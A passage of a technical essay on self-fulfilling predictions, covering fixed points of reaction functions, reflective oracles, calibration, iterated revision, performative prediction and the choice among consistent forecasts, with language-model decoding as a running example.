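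*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives the same example with a forecaster and a second person who controls the event. If that person hears the forecast first and makes the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can't be calibrated.

### Which jumps matter

With two options, the fixed point can disappear only if the actual probability of an option jumps from above the announced probability to below it as the announced probability rises. If an agent picks heads whenever it has announced at least a 50% chance of heads, and tails otherwise, the actual probability jumps upward at 50%, and both 0% and 100% are correct announcements.

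The size of the jump limits how far off the best announcement must be. Perdomo constructs a case in which the real probability is one percentage point above the announcement up to 50%, and one point below it from there on, so every announcement is off by exactly one point. As a practical source of jumps, Perdomo mentions that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities are below a fixed cut-off.

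In a language model, greedy decoding can make the probability of heads jump even if the token scores change smoothly. Suppose the score of "heads" exceeds that of "tails" by 4(0.5 − p) when the model has announced a probability p of heads. The lead is +0.04 after an announcement of 49% and −0.04 after 51%, so greedy decoding always picks heads in the first case and always picks tails in the second.

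### Smoothing the jump

Sampling the same model at a temperature τ above zero removes the jump. The probability of heads becomes

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(p − 0.5)))

with k = 4/τ. At p = 0.5 the exponent is zero, and since exp(0) = 1, f(0.5) is 1/2. So 50% is a fixed point for every k, and it is the only one because f falls as p rises. The last column below shows greedy decoding, with "tails" winning the tie at 50%.

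| Announced heads | k = 4 (τ = 1) | k = 40 (τ = 0.1) | k = 400 (τ = 0.01) | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 49% | 51.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 51% | 49.0% | 40.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 40.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

As k grows, the smoothed agent behaves more like the threshold agent, except after an announcement of exactly 50%. The fixed point also becomes harder to use. The curve is steepest at 50%, where its slope is −k/4, so the sensitivity L is k/4. At k = 40, announcing 51% instead of 50% lowers the real probability by about ten points. When k is above 4, repeated corrections overshoot instead of settling on 50%.

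Raising the temperature changes the agent itself, whereas *FixDT*, a post about a decision theory based on fixed points, proposes smoothing only the agent's beliefs about how it reacts. Its example, a statement that is true if the agent gives it a probability below 1/2, has the same reaction function as the threshold agent. *FixDT* requires the believed reaction function to be continuous and suggests treating this as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. An agent that isn't sure exactly where its threshold lies could therefore reasonably settle on 50%. But if its actual odds jump at 50%, it will still pick tails every time after announcing 50%.

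### Allowing any mixture at the jump

Another repair changes the agent's behavior only at the threshold, where the agent may now pick heads with any probability. The reaction function then gives a set of possible probabilities for each announcement:

F(p) = {1} if p < 1/2

F(p) = [0, 1] if p = 1/2

F(p) = {0} if p > 1/2

A fixed point of such a function is a p that belongs to F(p). Here it is 1/2, since 1/2 lies between 0 and 1.

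*Kakutani's fixed-point theorem*, from 1941, extends Brouwer's theorem to functions of this kind. If the set of possible announcements meets the conditions of Brouwer's theorem, a fixed point exists as long as F meets two more:

- For every p, F(p) is non-empty and convex. If the agent may pick heads with probability 0 or 1, it may also pick heads with any probability in between.
- F has a *closed graph*. If a series of announcements approaches p, and the probabilities they lead to approach q, then q belongs to F(p).

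The original threshold agent fails the closed-graph condition. Announcements of 49%, 49.9%, 49.99% and so on all lead to heads for certain, but an announcement of 50% doesn't. Allowing certain heads as well as certain tails at 50% would close the graph. But F(1/2) would then be {0, 1}, which isn't convex, and there would still be no fixed point.

One proof approximates F more and more closely by continuous functions. Each of these has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and a subsequence of these fixed points converges. Because F has a closed graph, the limit is a fixed point of F. The smoothed agents in the table are such approximations, and their fixed points are all at 50%.

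*When wishful thinking works* applies this repair to any discontinuous reaction function. The repair first adds to f(p) every value that f approaches as its input approaches p, then adds all mixtures of those values. The result always meets Kakutani's conditions, for any number of options.

For a correct announcement to exist, the agent has to randomize exactly at the threshold, and with the right odds. Kakutani's theorem shows only that a 50% chance of heads is one of the agent's possible responses to an announcement of 50%. If the agent picks heads 70% of the time after that announcement, the announcement is wrong and no correct one exists. An agent with its threshold at 70% would have to pick heads 70% of the time there.

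Game theory gives a reason to randomize at a threshold, but not a reason to use particular odds. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants them to differ announces her odds, her opponent will choose the side she is more likely to play, so she does best to play the other side, as the threshold agent does. If she announces 50% and her opponent chooses each side half the time, heads and tails are equally good for her, so she loses nothing by mixing them evenly or by always playing tails. A greedy decoder that breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as the order of words in its vocabulary, doesn't randomize at all.

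### Probabilities for statements about themselves

The liar paradox is a similar problem in logic. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't contain its own definition of truth, because it could then form a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for such a language to describe its own probabilities instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

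*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a system that assigns probabilities to sentences cannot follow the ideal rule of being certain that a sentence's probability lies between a and b exactly when it does. The sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1" is a counterexample. If its probability is below 1, the rule makes the system certain of that. The system is then certain of the sentence itself, so the probability is 1. But if the probability is 1, the system is certain that it is below 1, so by the rule it must be below 1.

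Christiano and his coauthors therefore keep only one direction of the rule. If a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it is. The rule no longer guarantees that the probability is in that range whenever the system is certain it is.

The threshold agent corresponds to a sentence G, defined as "the probability of G is below 1/2". The system can't give G a probability below 1/2, because it would then be certain that the probability is below 1/2, and so certain of G. Nor can it give G a probability above 1/2, because it would then be certain that G is false, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The system is then certain that the probability of G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in every narrower interval around 1/2. But it can remain unsure whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly below. If it gives "very slightly below" a probability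 of 1/2, G also has a probability of 1/2. The mixture at the threshold comes from the system's uncertainty about the exact probability it gives G.

The proof that such a system exists uses a function F that maps each assignment of probabilities P to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the correct intervals for P's probabilities. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a P that belongs to F(P), which means that P gives probability 1 to the correct intervals for its own probabilities.

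A system still contradicts itself if it is certain of the general statement that it satisfies the weakened rule. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges, the proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to compute one. Later work, such as *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, looked for assignments that a program could approach through successive approximations.

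### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use Kakutani's theorem to let programs predict one another. In this setting an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A program can ask it about any program that is sure to finish and output 0 or 1, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each query consists of a program M and a probability p, and means roughly "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle follows this rule:

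- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The threshold agent becomes a program that asks whether its own probability of heads is greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite. With heads and "yes" both written as 1, and O for the oracle's answer, the program is

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5)

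If M picked heads more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would always pick tails. If M picked heads less than half the time, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always pick heads. The only consistent probability of heads is therefore exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time. If M asked about 70% instead, it would pick heads 70% of the time, and the oracle would answer yes 30% of the time.

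These odds have to work for all programs together, since the answer about one program can affect what another does. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle with suitable odds for every query. They also show that agents who use it to pick the action with the higher expected payoff play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player picks heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

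Reflective oracles are idealized devices, but computers can approximate some of what they make possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct strategies for games against unknown opponents. These strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on them, though it may be unable to tell how close it is.

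Any program can use the oracle to find M's odds to any precision. The oracle will answer yes at 49% and no at 51%. But at exactly 50%, where M queries it, the answer is random, so M never gets a reliable answer about which side of its threshold it is on. An agent that reads its own announcement in plain text, however, can see that "50%" is not below 50%. The repair therefore doesn't work for a language model that reads its own announcement, unless the model also randomizes with the right odds when the announcement is at the threshold.

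### Rounded predictions

Even if an agent's odds change smoothly with its prediction, it may be unable to write down its fixed point, because it can write only finitely many numbers.

Let p* be a fixed point, and let the available announcements be a distance s apart. The nearest one, r, is at most s/2 away from p*. Announcing r instead of p* moves the real probability by at most L times that distance, where L is the sensitivity. Since f(p*) = p*, the error is

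|f(r) − r| ≤ |f(r) − f(p*)| + |p* − r| ≤ L × s/2 + s/2 = (1 + L) × s/2

Take an agent with

f(p) = 0.77 − 0.5p

that announces its odds in steps of 10%. Its fixed point is 0.77/1.5, or about 51.3%. Announcing 50% leads to heads 52% of the time, an error of two points. Announcing 60% leads to 47%, an error of 13 points, and every other announcement is also off by more than two points. With L = 0.5 and s = 10 points, the bound is 7.5 points. The agent does better because its fixed point happens to be close to 50%. If the reaction function were 0.825 − 0.5p, the fixed point would be 55%, and the best announcements, 50% and 60%, would each be off by the full 7.5 points.

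More decimal places reduce the error. The agent with the fixed point near 51.3% is off by half a point if it announces 51%, and by a twentieth of a point if it announces 51.3%. It can't eliminate the error by adding decimal places, because 0.51333... never ends, but it could announce the fraction 77/150. An experimenter would hardly notice these errors, since even the two-point error is well within the margin of error for 480 replies.

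When an agent rounds its predictions, a steep enough reaction function causes errors almost as bad as a jump would. Suppose that the smoothed agent with k = 400 has its midpoint at 50.5% instead of 50%, and that it announces only whole percentages. Its reaction function is continuous and has a fixed point at about 50.5%. But announcing 50% leads to heads 88% of the time, and announcing 51% leads to heads 12% of the time. Any whole percentage it announces is therefore wrong by at least 38 points.

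A language model may also react differently to its own prediction depending on whether it writes "50%", "1 in 2" or "even odds", even though these mean the same thing. In that case the reaction function depends on the wording as well as the number, and an experimenter has to measure it for the exact words the model uses.

### Sampled predictions

A language model usually samples its announcement as well as its choice, so it may announce a 50% chance of heads in one run and 60% in another. Its announcements can then be accurate in two senses. The model is *right on average* if the average announced probability equals the overall frequency of heads. It is *right for every report* if every announcement it might make is a fixed point.

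The agent with f(p) = 0.77 − 0.5p can be right on average even if it can only announce multiples of 10%. If it announces 50% in 13 runs out of 15 and 60% in the other two, its average announcement is about 51.3%, and it picks heads in about 51.3% of runs. But each announcement is wrong. The real probability of heads is 2 percentage points higher than announced after "50%" and 13 points lower after "60%". The errors cancel because the agent announces "50%" 6.5 times as often as "60%".

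The threshold agent can also be right on average, by announcing 49% in half its runs and 51% in the other half. It picks heads every time after "49%" and tails every time after "51%", so each announcement is wrong by 51 percentage points, but the average announcement and the frequency of heads are both 50%. Kakutani's theorem requires an even mixture at the threshold, and here that mixture comes from randomizing the announcement instead of the choice.

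A forecaster can be right on average without knowing anything about the event. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes methods that choose each forecast to correct past errors. In the simplest example, the first forecast is 0, and each later forecast is 1 if the event happened in the previous round and 0 if it didn't. After T rounds, the average forecast is within 1/T of the event's frequency, whatever the outcomes. Against the threshold agent, the forecast probability of heads would alternate between 0% and 100%, and the agent would pick heads after each 0% and tails after each 100%. Every forecast would be as wrong as possible, but after any even number of rounds the average forecast would equal the frequency of heads, 50%.

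There are standards between these two. Perdomo multiplies each error by a weight c(p) that may depend on the announcement p, and requires the average of the results to be close to zero:

average of c(p) × (y − p) ≈ 0

where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If c(p) is always 1, the forecaster only has to be right on average, which Perdomo identifies as the standard in the 1954 papers by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani. If the condition must hold exactly for every bounded weight, the forecaster has to be right for every report. A weight of 1 for "60%" and 0 for everything else, for example, would expose the 13-point error.

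Perdomo's efficient method works even if the reaction function jumps. For weights that depend on the announcement, however, the guarantee covers only limited collections, such as any finite set of weights that change continuously with p. In his example of a jump, a forecaster can announce 50% half the time and a number just above 50% the other half. The two errors are one point each, in opposite directions. Any continuous weight has nearly the same value at both announcements, so the weighted errors nearly cancel, but they would not cancel under a weight that jumps at 50%.

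Foster and Hart similarly distinguish ordinary calibration, which checks each forecast value separately, from *smooth calibration*, which pools nearby values. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but they are right when pooled, since it rains on 90 of the 300 days. A forecaster who randomizes can guarantee ordinary calibration only if whoever controls the event decides without knowing the forecast, but an agent that has its own announcement in its context knows the forecast. Foster and Hart prove that smooth calibration is still achievable in this case, even without randomizing. Against the threshold agent, alternating between 50.01% and 49.99% achieves it.

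If the reaction function is continuous, Foster and Hart show that smooth calibration forces most of the forecasts to be close to fixed points. Nearby announcements lead to nearly the same odds, so their errors can't cancel as they do across a jump. For the threshold agent, announcements of 49.99% and 50.01% together match the frequency of heads over many runs, but someone who reads a single conversation sees only one announcement, which is off by about 50 points.

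## What happens when predictions are revised again and again

One way to look for a consistent self-prediction is to announce a probability p that the agent will take some action, find the probability f(p) that it takes the action after hearing p, and then announce f(p). Repeating this step is called *fixed-point iteration*. If f is continuous and the announcements converge, their limit is a fixed point of f.

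Forecasters who find that events they call 90% likely happen only 80% of the time often start saying 80%. *FixDT* points out that the 80% may itself be a reaction to the forecast of 90%. After a forecast of 80%, the actual frequency might fall to 70% or rise to 100%.

The agent with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p shows the procedure working. Starting from an announcement of 100% heads, the announcements are

100%, 20%, 68%, 39.2%, 56.5%, 46.1%, 52.3%, ...

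The revised predictions alternate above and below the fixed point at 50%, and each is 0.6 times as far from it as the one before. After eight revisions, the prediction is within one percentage point of the fixed point.

An experimenter who repeatedly revises a language model's prediction has to write each number into a fresh copy of the context, because f describes a context with only one announcement. If the model instead corrected itself from 100% to 20% to 68% in a single context, all three numbers would be present, and it might react to them differently.

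The experimenter's estimates of f(p) will be slightly off, but in this example the errors don't keep building up, because each revision shrinks earlier errors to 0.6 of their size. If every estimate is within one point of the truth, the errors together add at most 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 points.

### Which fixed points attract

Let p* be a fixed point and s the slope of f there, meaning the change in f(p) per unit of change in p. Close to p*, the graph of f is almost a straight line, so

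f(p) − p* ≈ s × (p − p*)

One revision therefore multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about s, and n revisions multiply it by about sⁿ. If s is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is *attracting*. If s is below −1 or above 1, the distance grows and the fixed point is *repelling*. The announcements stay on one side of the fixed point if the slope s is positive and alternate sides if it is negative.

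The slope test applies only to announcements that start close enough to the fixed point. A sensitivity L below 1 is a stronger condition because it limits the slope everywhere, which guarantees convergence from any starting announcement.

A slope of exactly 1 or −1 at a fixed point doesn't settle whether repeated revisions converge to it. The smoothed threshold agent at temperature 1 (k = 4) has a slope of −1 at its fixed point of 50%. Its announcements converge, but starting from 60%, it takes about 3,700 revisions to get within one percentage point of 50%.

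### Overshooting

At a temperature of 0.5, the same agent has k = 8, and the slope at 50% is −2. An announcement one point above 50% leads to a probability about two points below it, and announcing that probability leads to one about four points above. The announcements move away from 50% until the curve flattens. They end up alternating between about 2% and 98%, each wrong by about 96 points, although an announcement of 50% would have been correct.

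Averaging prevents this. Instead of replacing the old announcement with the observed odds, the experimenter moves only part of the way towards them:

next announcement = (1 − w) × p + w × f(p)

where w is the weight on the observed odds, between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the fixed points, because the right-hand side equals p only if f(p) = p. But it changes the slope from s to 1 − w + ws. With s = −2 and w = 1/2, the new slope is −1/2, so 50% becomes attracting.

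| Revisions | Announcing the observed odds | Averaging old and observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 2 | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 7% | 49% |
| 4 | 97% | 51% |
| 5 | 2% | 50% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |

A steeper downward reaction requires smaller steps. The new slope stays above −1 only if w is less than 2/(1 − s), which is 2/3 for a slope of −2 and about 0.18 for a slope of −10. If s is above 1, averaging doesn't help, because the new slope is also above 1 for every positive w.

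Averaging also works for the player of rock, paper, scissors who counters its own announcement. Plain revision changes the announced odds of rock, paper and scissors from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 50% and 30%, then to 30%, 20% and 50%, and then back to the start. If each revision instead gives equal weight to the old announcement and the observed odds, it halves the distance to the fixed point, where each option has a probability of one third.

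Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that learns by gradient ascent, adjusting its forecast in small steps that raise its score. Under the quadratic rule, a common strictly proper scoring rule, each step moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way from p to f(p), which is the same as taking a weighted average of the two. The forecaster can do this without knowing f(p) by moving its forecast slightly towards 100% after each heads and slightly towards 0% after each tails, since these steps point towards f(p) on average. The steps lead to fixed points only because the forecaster treats the odds as given when working out how to improve its score. If it also counted its own influence on the odds, it would be aiming for performative optimality instead.

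When f is close to a straight line, an experimenter can skip most of the revisions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two are enough to calculate the fixed point, even if further revisions would move away from it. Call the first three announcements p₀, p₁ and p₂. Then

s = (p₂ − p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)

p* = (p₁ − s × p₀) / (1 − s)

The agent with k = 8 revises its prediction from 51% to 48% and then to 54%. Dividing the second change by the first gives a slope of 6/(−3), or −2, and the fixed point is (0.48 + 2 × 0.51)/3, or 50%.

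### The bank run

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run has three correct forecasts to find. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

At a fixed point one of the three brackets is zero, so the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the other two:

- At 10%, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4.
- At 60%, it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225.
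- At 90%, it is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64.

Repeated corrections lead every forecast that starts below 60% to 10%, and every forecast that starts above 60% to 90%. If the newspaper first prints 50% and corrects its forecast each day, it next prints 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and gets within a percentage point of 10% after eleven corrections. If it starts at 70%, it next prints 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and gets within a percentage point of 90% after twelve.

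A repelling fixed point is still a correct forecast, and forecasts near it can be very accurate. If the newspaper prints 59%, the real probability is about 58.8%, an error too small to notice. But replacing each forecast with the probability it produces makes the error larger each time. A search between 50% and 70% by repeated halving can find the 60% forecast whether or not the fixed point attracts.

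In a similar example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would be correct once they had read it, though 80% only "precariously". If 80% is a repelling fixed point between two attracting ones, asking repeatedly will lead her away from it, to 10% if her chances without any answer are below 80% and to 90% if they are above.

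*FixDT* argues that repulsion also limits what an agent can learn about its own influence. An agent sees only outcomes, such as heads or tails, not the probabilities behind them. These outcomes tend to support beliefs that pull the agent's prediction toward a nearby fixed point if that point is attracting, but count against such beliefs if it is repelling. The post therefore suggests, by a heuristic argument rather than a proof, that agents can learn attracting fixed points but probably not repelling ones. It adds that the attracting ones may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

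One example is a news network that forecasts how many banks will collapse each week. Whatever number it gives, about 5% more banks collapse. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts to match, and the number of collapses doubles in about 14 revisions. A forecast of zero would be correct, but it is a repelling fixed point with a slope of 1.05, so revisions move any higher forecast further from zero. The network's executives consider cutting every forecast by 10%. This would lower the slope to 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, and the number of collapses would gradually fall. But the published numbers would no longer be honest forecasts, and viewers who noticed the cut could reverse it.

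### Retraining predictive models

Companies go through the same loop when they retrain predictive models on new data. For example, a bank may charge a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, and the bank trains its next model on the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced *performative prediction* as a general account of such feedback.

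In their framework, a model has parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces data with a distribution D(θ) that depends on those parameters. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. *Repeated risk minimization* deploys a model, collects the data, and picks the parameters that would have done best on them:

next θ = the θ′ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ)

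A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model. It is then the best model for the data it produces.

Self-prediction is a simple case with one parameter, the announced probability p. Each data point y is 1 for heads or 0 for tails. For a given set of outcomes, the average minimizes the squared loss (y − p)², and in the long run that average is f(p). Retraining therefore replaces p with f(p), so a prediction is stable when it is a fixed point of f. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same predictions are stable under any strictly proper scoring rule.

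Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also use coins as an example. Suppose a model predicts the chance of heads for two kinds of coin, which land heads 70% and 30% of the time if nobody makes predictions. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the real chance shifts a quarter of a point from its original value in the same direction. A model trained on the original coins predicts 70% and 30%, and using it moves the real chances to 75% and 25%. A retrained model predicts those, which moves the chances to about 76.3% and 23.8%. With further retraining, the predictions and the real chances converge on about 76.7% and 23.3%.

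Their main theorem states that retraining converges to a single stable model from any start if

L × β / γ < 1

The three constants are:

- *L*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The authors measure the movement by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the least average distance by which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
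- *β*, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The gradient shows how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter.
- *γ*, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on all sides of its lowest point.

Suppose two deployed models are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most L × r, so the gradients of their average losses differ by at most β × L × r. If the losses have curvature of at least γ, their minimums are at most β × L × r/γ apart. The distance between the two retrained models is therefore at most ρ × r, where ρ = Lβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, Banach's theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. If each retraining multiplies the distance to that model by exactly ρ, reducing it a hundredfold takes 7 retrainings at ρ = 0.5 and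 459 at ρ = 0.99. For an agent predicting its own coin with squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that L is below 1.

Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is a small multiple of θ, such as 0.01θ, and the loss is y × θ. This loss has no curvature, so the best response to any positive y is −1 and the best response to any negative y is 1. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model influences the outcome, unless it starts at 0, the only stable model.

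A common way to add curvature is *regularization*, a penalty on large parameters or predictions. Hardt shows that when outcomes depend linearly on predictions, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. Unlike averaging, the penalty moves the fixed point. Suppose a road has a delay of 9 minutes if drivers expect none, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by 2 minutes. The only correct forecast is 3 minutes. Plain retraining moves away from it, since a forecast of 4 leads to 1 and then to 7. If the loss also includes twice the square of the forecast, retraining settles on 1.8 minutes, but the real delay is then 5.4. Hardt's formulas can recover the correct forecast from the penalized one if the strength of the feedback is known. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for probability forecasts because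 they would reward inaccurate reports even when a forecast had no influence on the outcome.

### Strong and sudden reactions

Many real reactions don't meet the condition on ρ. In Wisconsin's public schools, for example, students' chance of graduating jumped at the cut-off for extra help, and no finite L bounds a jump. Even for continuous reactions, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is above 1, any method may need exponentially many retrainings to find a stable model.

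Recent work avoids both problems by looking for a stable *mixture* of models, from which the forecaster draws one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. Perdomo obtains one by saving the model from each round of his error-correcting method and choosing among the saved models at random. After n rounds, the calibration error is at most on the order of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. The result applies when predictions change outcomes but not the other data about a person, such as age or medical history.

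Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove that restriction by using *no-regret* algorithms. An algorithm's average regret is its average loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and for a no-regret algorithm it falls to zero or below over many rounds. This holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to a model is one case of such an opponent, so the proof needs no assumption about how the population reacts. An equal mixture of all the algorithm's models is stable, up to an error equal to the average regret.

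With squared loss, one such algorithm is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest. The threshold agent shows the difference. Plain retraining alternates between 0% and 100%. Retraining on the whole history, starting from 0%, announces

0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, ...

and gets ever closer to 50%. But no announcement is correct, since the agent always picks tails after 50% and always picks heads after 43%. The mixture is stable because these errors cancel over many rounds.

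This approach can require deploying many models. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give a faster method. For a model with d parameters and an allowed error of e, the number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/e), rather than as a power of 1/e as in the earlier method. Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore adds a similar number of deployments, whereas in the earlier method it multiplies the total.

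They also show that the randomness is unnecessary if ρ is at most 1, because the average of the models in the mixture their method finds is then itself a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate forever, as it does for an agent with f(p) = 1 − p. Averaging cannot produce a stable model for the threshold agent, because that agent has no fixed point.

A stable forecast may also be nearly useless. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have the highest expected loss of any available predictor, when each predictor is judged on the outcomes it would itself cause. A simple example is an agent that uses a random number generator to pick heads with whatever probability it announces. If it announces 50%, the forecast is correct and revision will never change it, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the agent will pick heads.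 An announcement of 100% would be equally correct and would make the choice fully predictable.

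## Choosing among several consistent predictions

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time, so accuracy can't settle which to print. More data wouldn't help, because the results would confirm whichever forecast it printed. If the newspaper prints 90% for a hundred such banks, about 90 of them have a run, and if it prints 10%, about 10 do, a difference of about 80 bank runs. Something other than accuracy therefore determines the number, whether the editors' wishes, the value at which they began their search, or the order in which a program lists its solutions.

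Some ways of scoring forecasts break ties between consistent predictions by favoring confident ones, but a better forecast score doesn't make a bank run desirable. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale raised the same issue about credit scores in a law review article quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They wrote that scores require "moral justification" when they help create the financial distress they are presented as only indicating. A lender can't justify a low score by its accuracy alone if a higher score would have been just as accurate.

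### When every prediction is consistent

In the extreme case, the agent uses a random number generator to act exactly as it predicts, so f(p) = p for every p. When asked for its odds, this agent sets them by answering. If heads pays 10 and tails pays 4, predicting heads with probability p gives an expected payoff of 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. Predicting 50% gives 7 and predicting 100% gives 10, and both predictions are accurate.

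The philosopher David Velleman thinks that human intentions are similar. According to *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes by Holton, Velleman holds that an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. If a diner believes in this way that she will order the fish, she orders it, and the same is true of the soup. The two beliefs contradict each other, but she would be right whichever she adopted. Velleman thinks this explains a good deal about freedom. Intentions in his account are all-or-nothing, though, and a diner who predicts a 70% chance of ordering fish still needs some way to choose it with that probability.

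A tiny bias is enough to remove the freedom to predict anything. Suppose that the agent follows its prediction, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have picked tails, it picks heads instead:

f(p) = p + 0.01(1 − p)

The only fixed point is now 100%. An agent that starts at 50% and keeps correcting its prediction reaches 75% after 69 revisions and 99% after 390. At each step, its prediction is off by at most one percentage point, an error that an experimenter would struggle to detect.

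### Taking the prediction with the best consequences

*When wishful thinking works* describes Garrabrant's proposal to adopt the fixed point with the highest expected utility. In the post's example, a placebo can cure a patient even if she knows it is a placebo, provided she believes it will work. She may as well believe this, since she will then be right and get better. For an agent that acts as it predicts, the same rule amounts to ordinary decision-making. The agent with payoffs of 10 and 4 predicts heads with certainty and then picks heads.

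*The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) defends a similar rule for people: when a belief is self-fulfilling, one ought to believe whatever would be best if true. Antill argues that in these cases a reason for thinking something good can also be a genuine reason for thinking it true, even though this sounds like wishful thinking.

If the aim is good consequences, why consider only fixed points? Suppose that confidence makes a student study less, so that her chance of passing an exam is

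f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

where p is the chance she believes she has. Believing that she has no chance would give her the best odds, 90%. But if she adopts that belief because it leads to 90%, then 90% is what she really expects, and a student who expects 90% passes only 45% of the time. *When wishful thinking works* concludes that one can't choose a belief for its consequences unless it is a fixed point. Here the only one is 60%.

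This argument applies to beliefs but not to announcements, because an agent can announce 0% while privately expecting 90%. Restricting announcements to fixed points therefore needs a different justification, which is that any other announcement would be false.

*FixDT*, which Abram Demski published in 2023, turns the proposal into a decision theory. The agent begins with a function b, which gives the probabilities it expects to result from each set of probabilities p that it might adopt. It then has to satisfy two constraints:

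- *Epistemic constraint:* the agent must adopt a fixed point, a p with b(p) = p.
- *Instrumental constraint:* among the fixed points, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

In the newspaper example, the epistemic constraint leaves forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The instrumental constraint then leads to 10% if the owners want to avoid runs, or 90% if they have bet against the bank. Readers who checked the forecasts against events would find the newspaper equally honest in either case.

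The theory was also meant to cover physical actions. An engineer could wire a robot's motor to switch on when the robot assigns a high enough probability to the motor moving. The robot would then act by choosing what to predict. It would not need a separate list of possible actions, because anything in the world that responds to its probabilities in this way would be an action.

The rule also gives an agent influence over other people who respond to its predictions. Suppose that Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the cinema and he prefers the theatre. Bob knows how likely Ann is to choose each one and always makes his best reply. If Ann acts as she predicts and picks the fixed point that is best for her, she predicts the cinema with certainty, and Bob goes there too. *When wishful thinking works* notes that such a player gets the Nash equilibrium she likes best.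 The paper is less definite about what happens if both players use the rule, because neither can then treat the other's reply as given.

### Learning which predictions would have been consistent

Demski gives reasons to be pessimistic about his own theory. The agent can use the rule only if it knows how the world reacts to its predictions, and it may not be able to learn this from experience.

In *FixDT*, the agent's function b is a weighted average of several hypotheses about the reaction. After each outcome, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that were pulling its prediction in the right direction. Demski considers a false hypothesis that pulls every prediction halfway towards a bad fixed point. With the bank's figures, and 90% as the bad fixed point, this hypothesis is

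h(p) = (p + 0.9)/2

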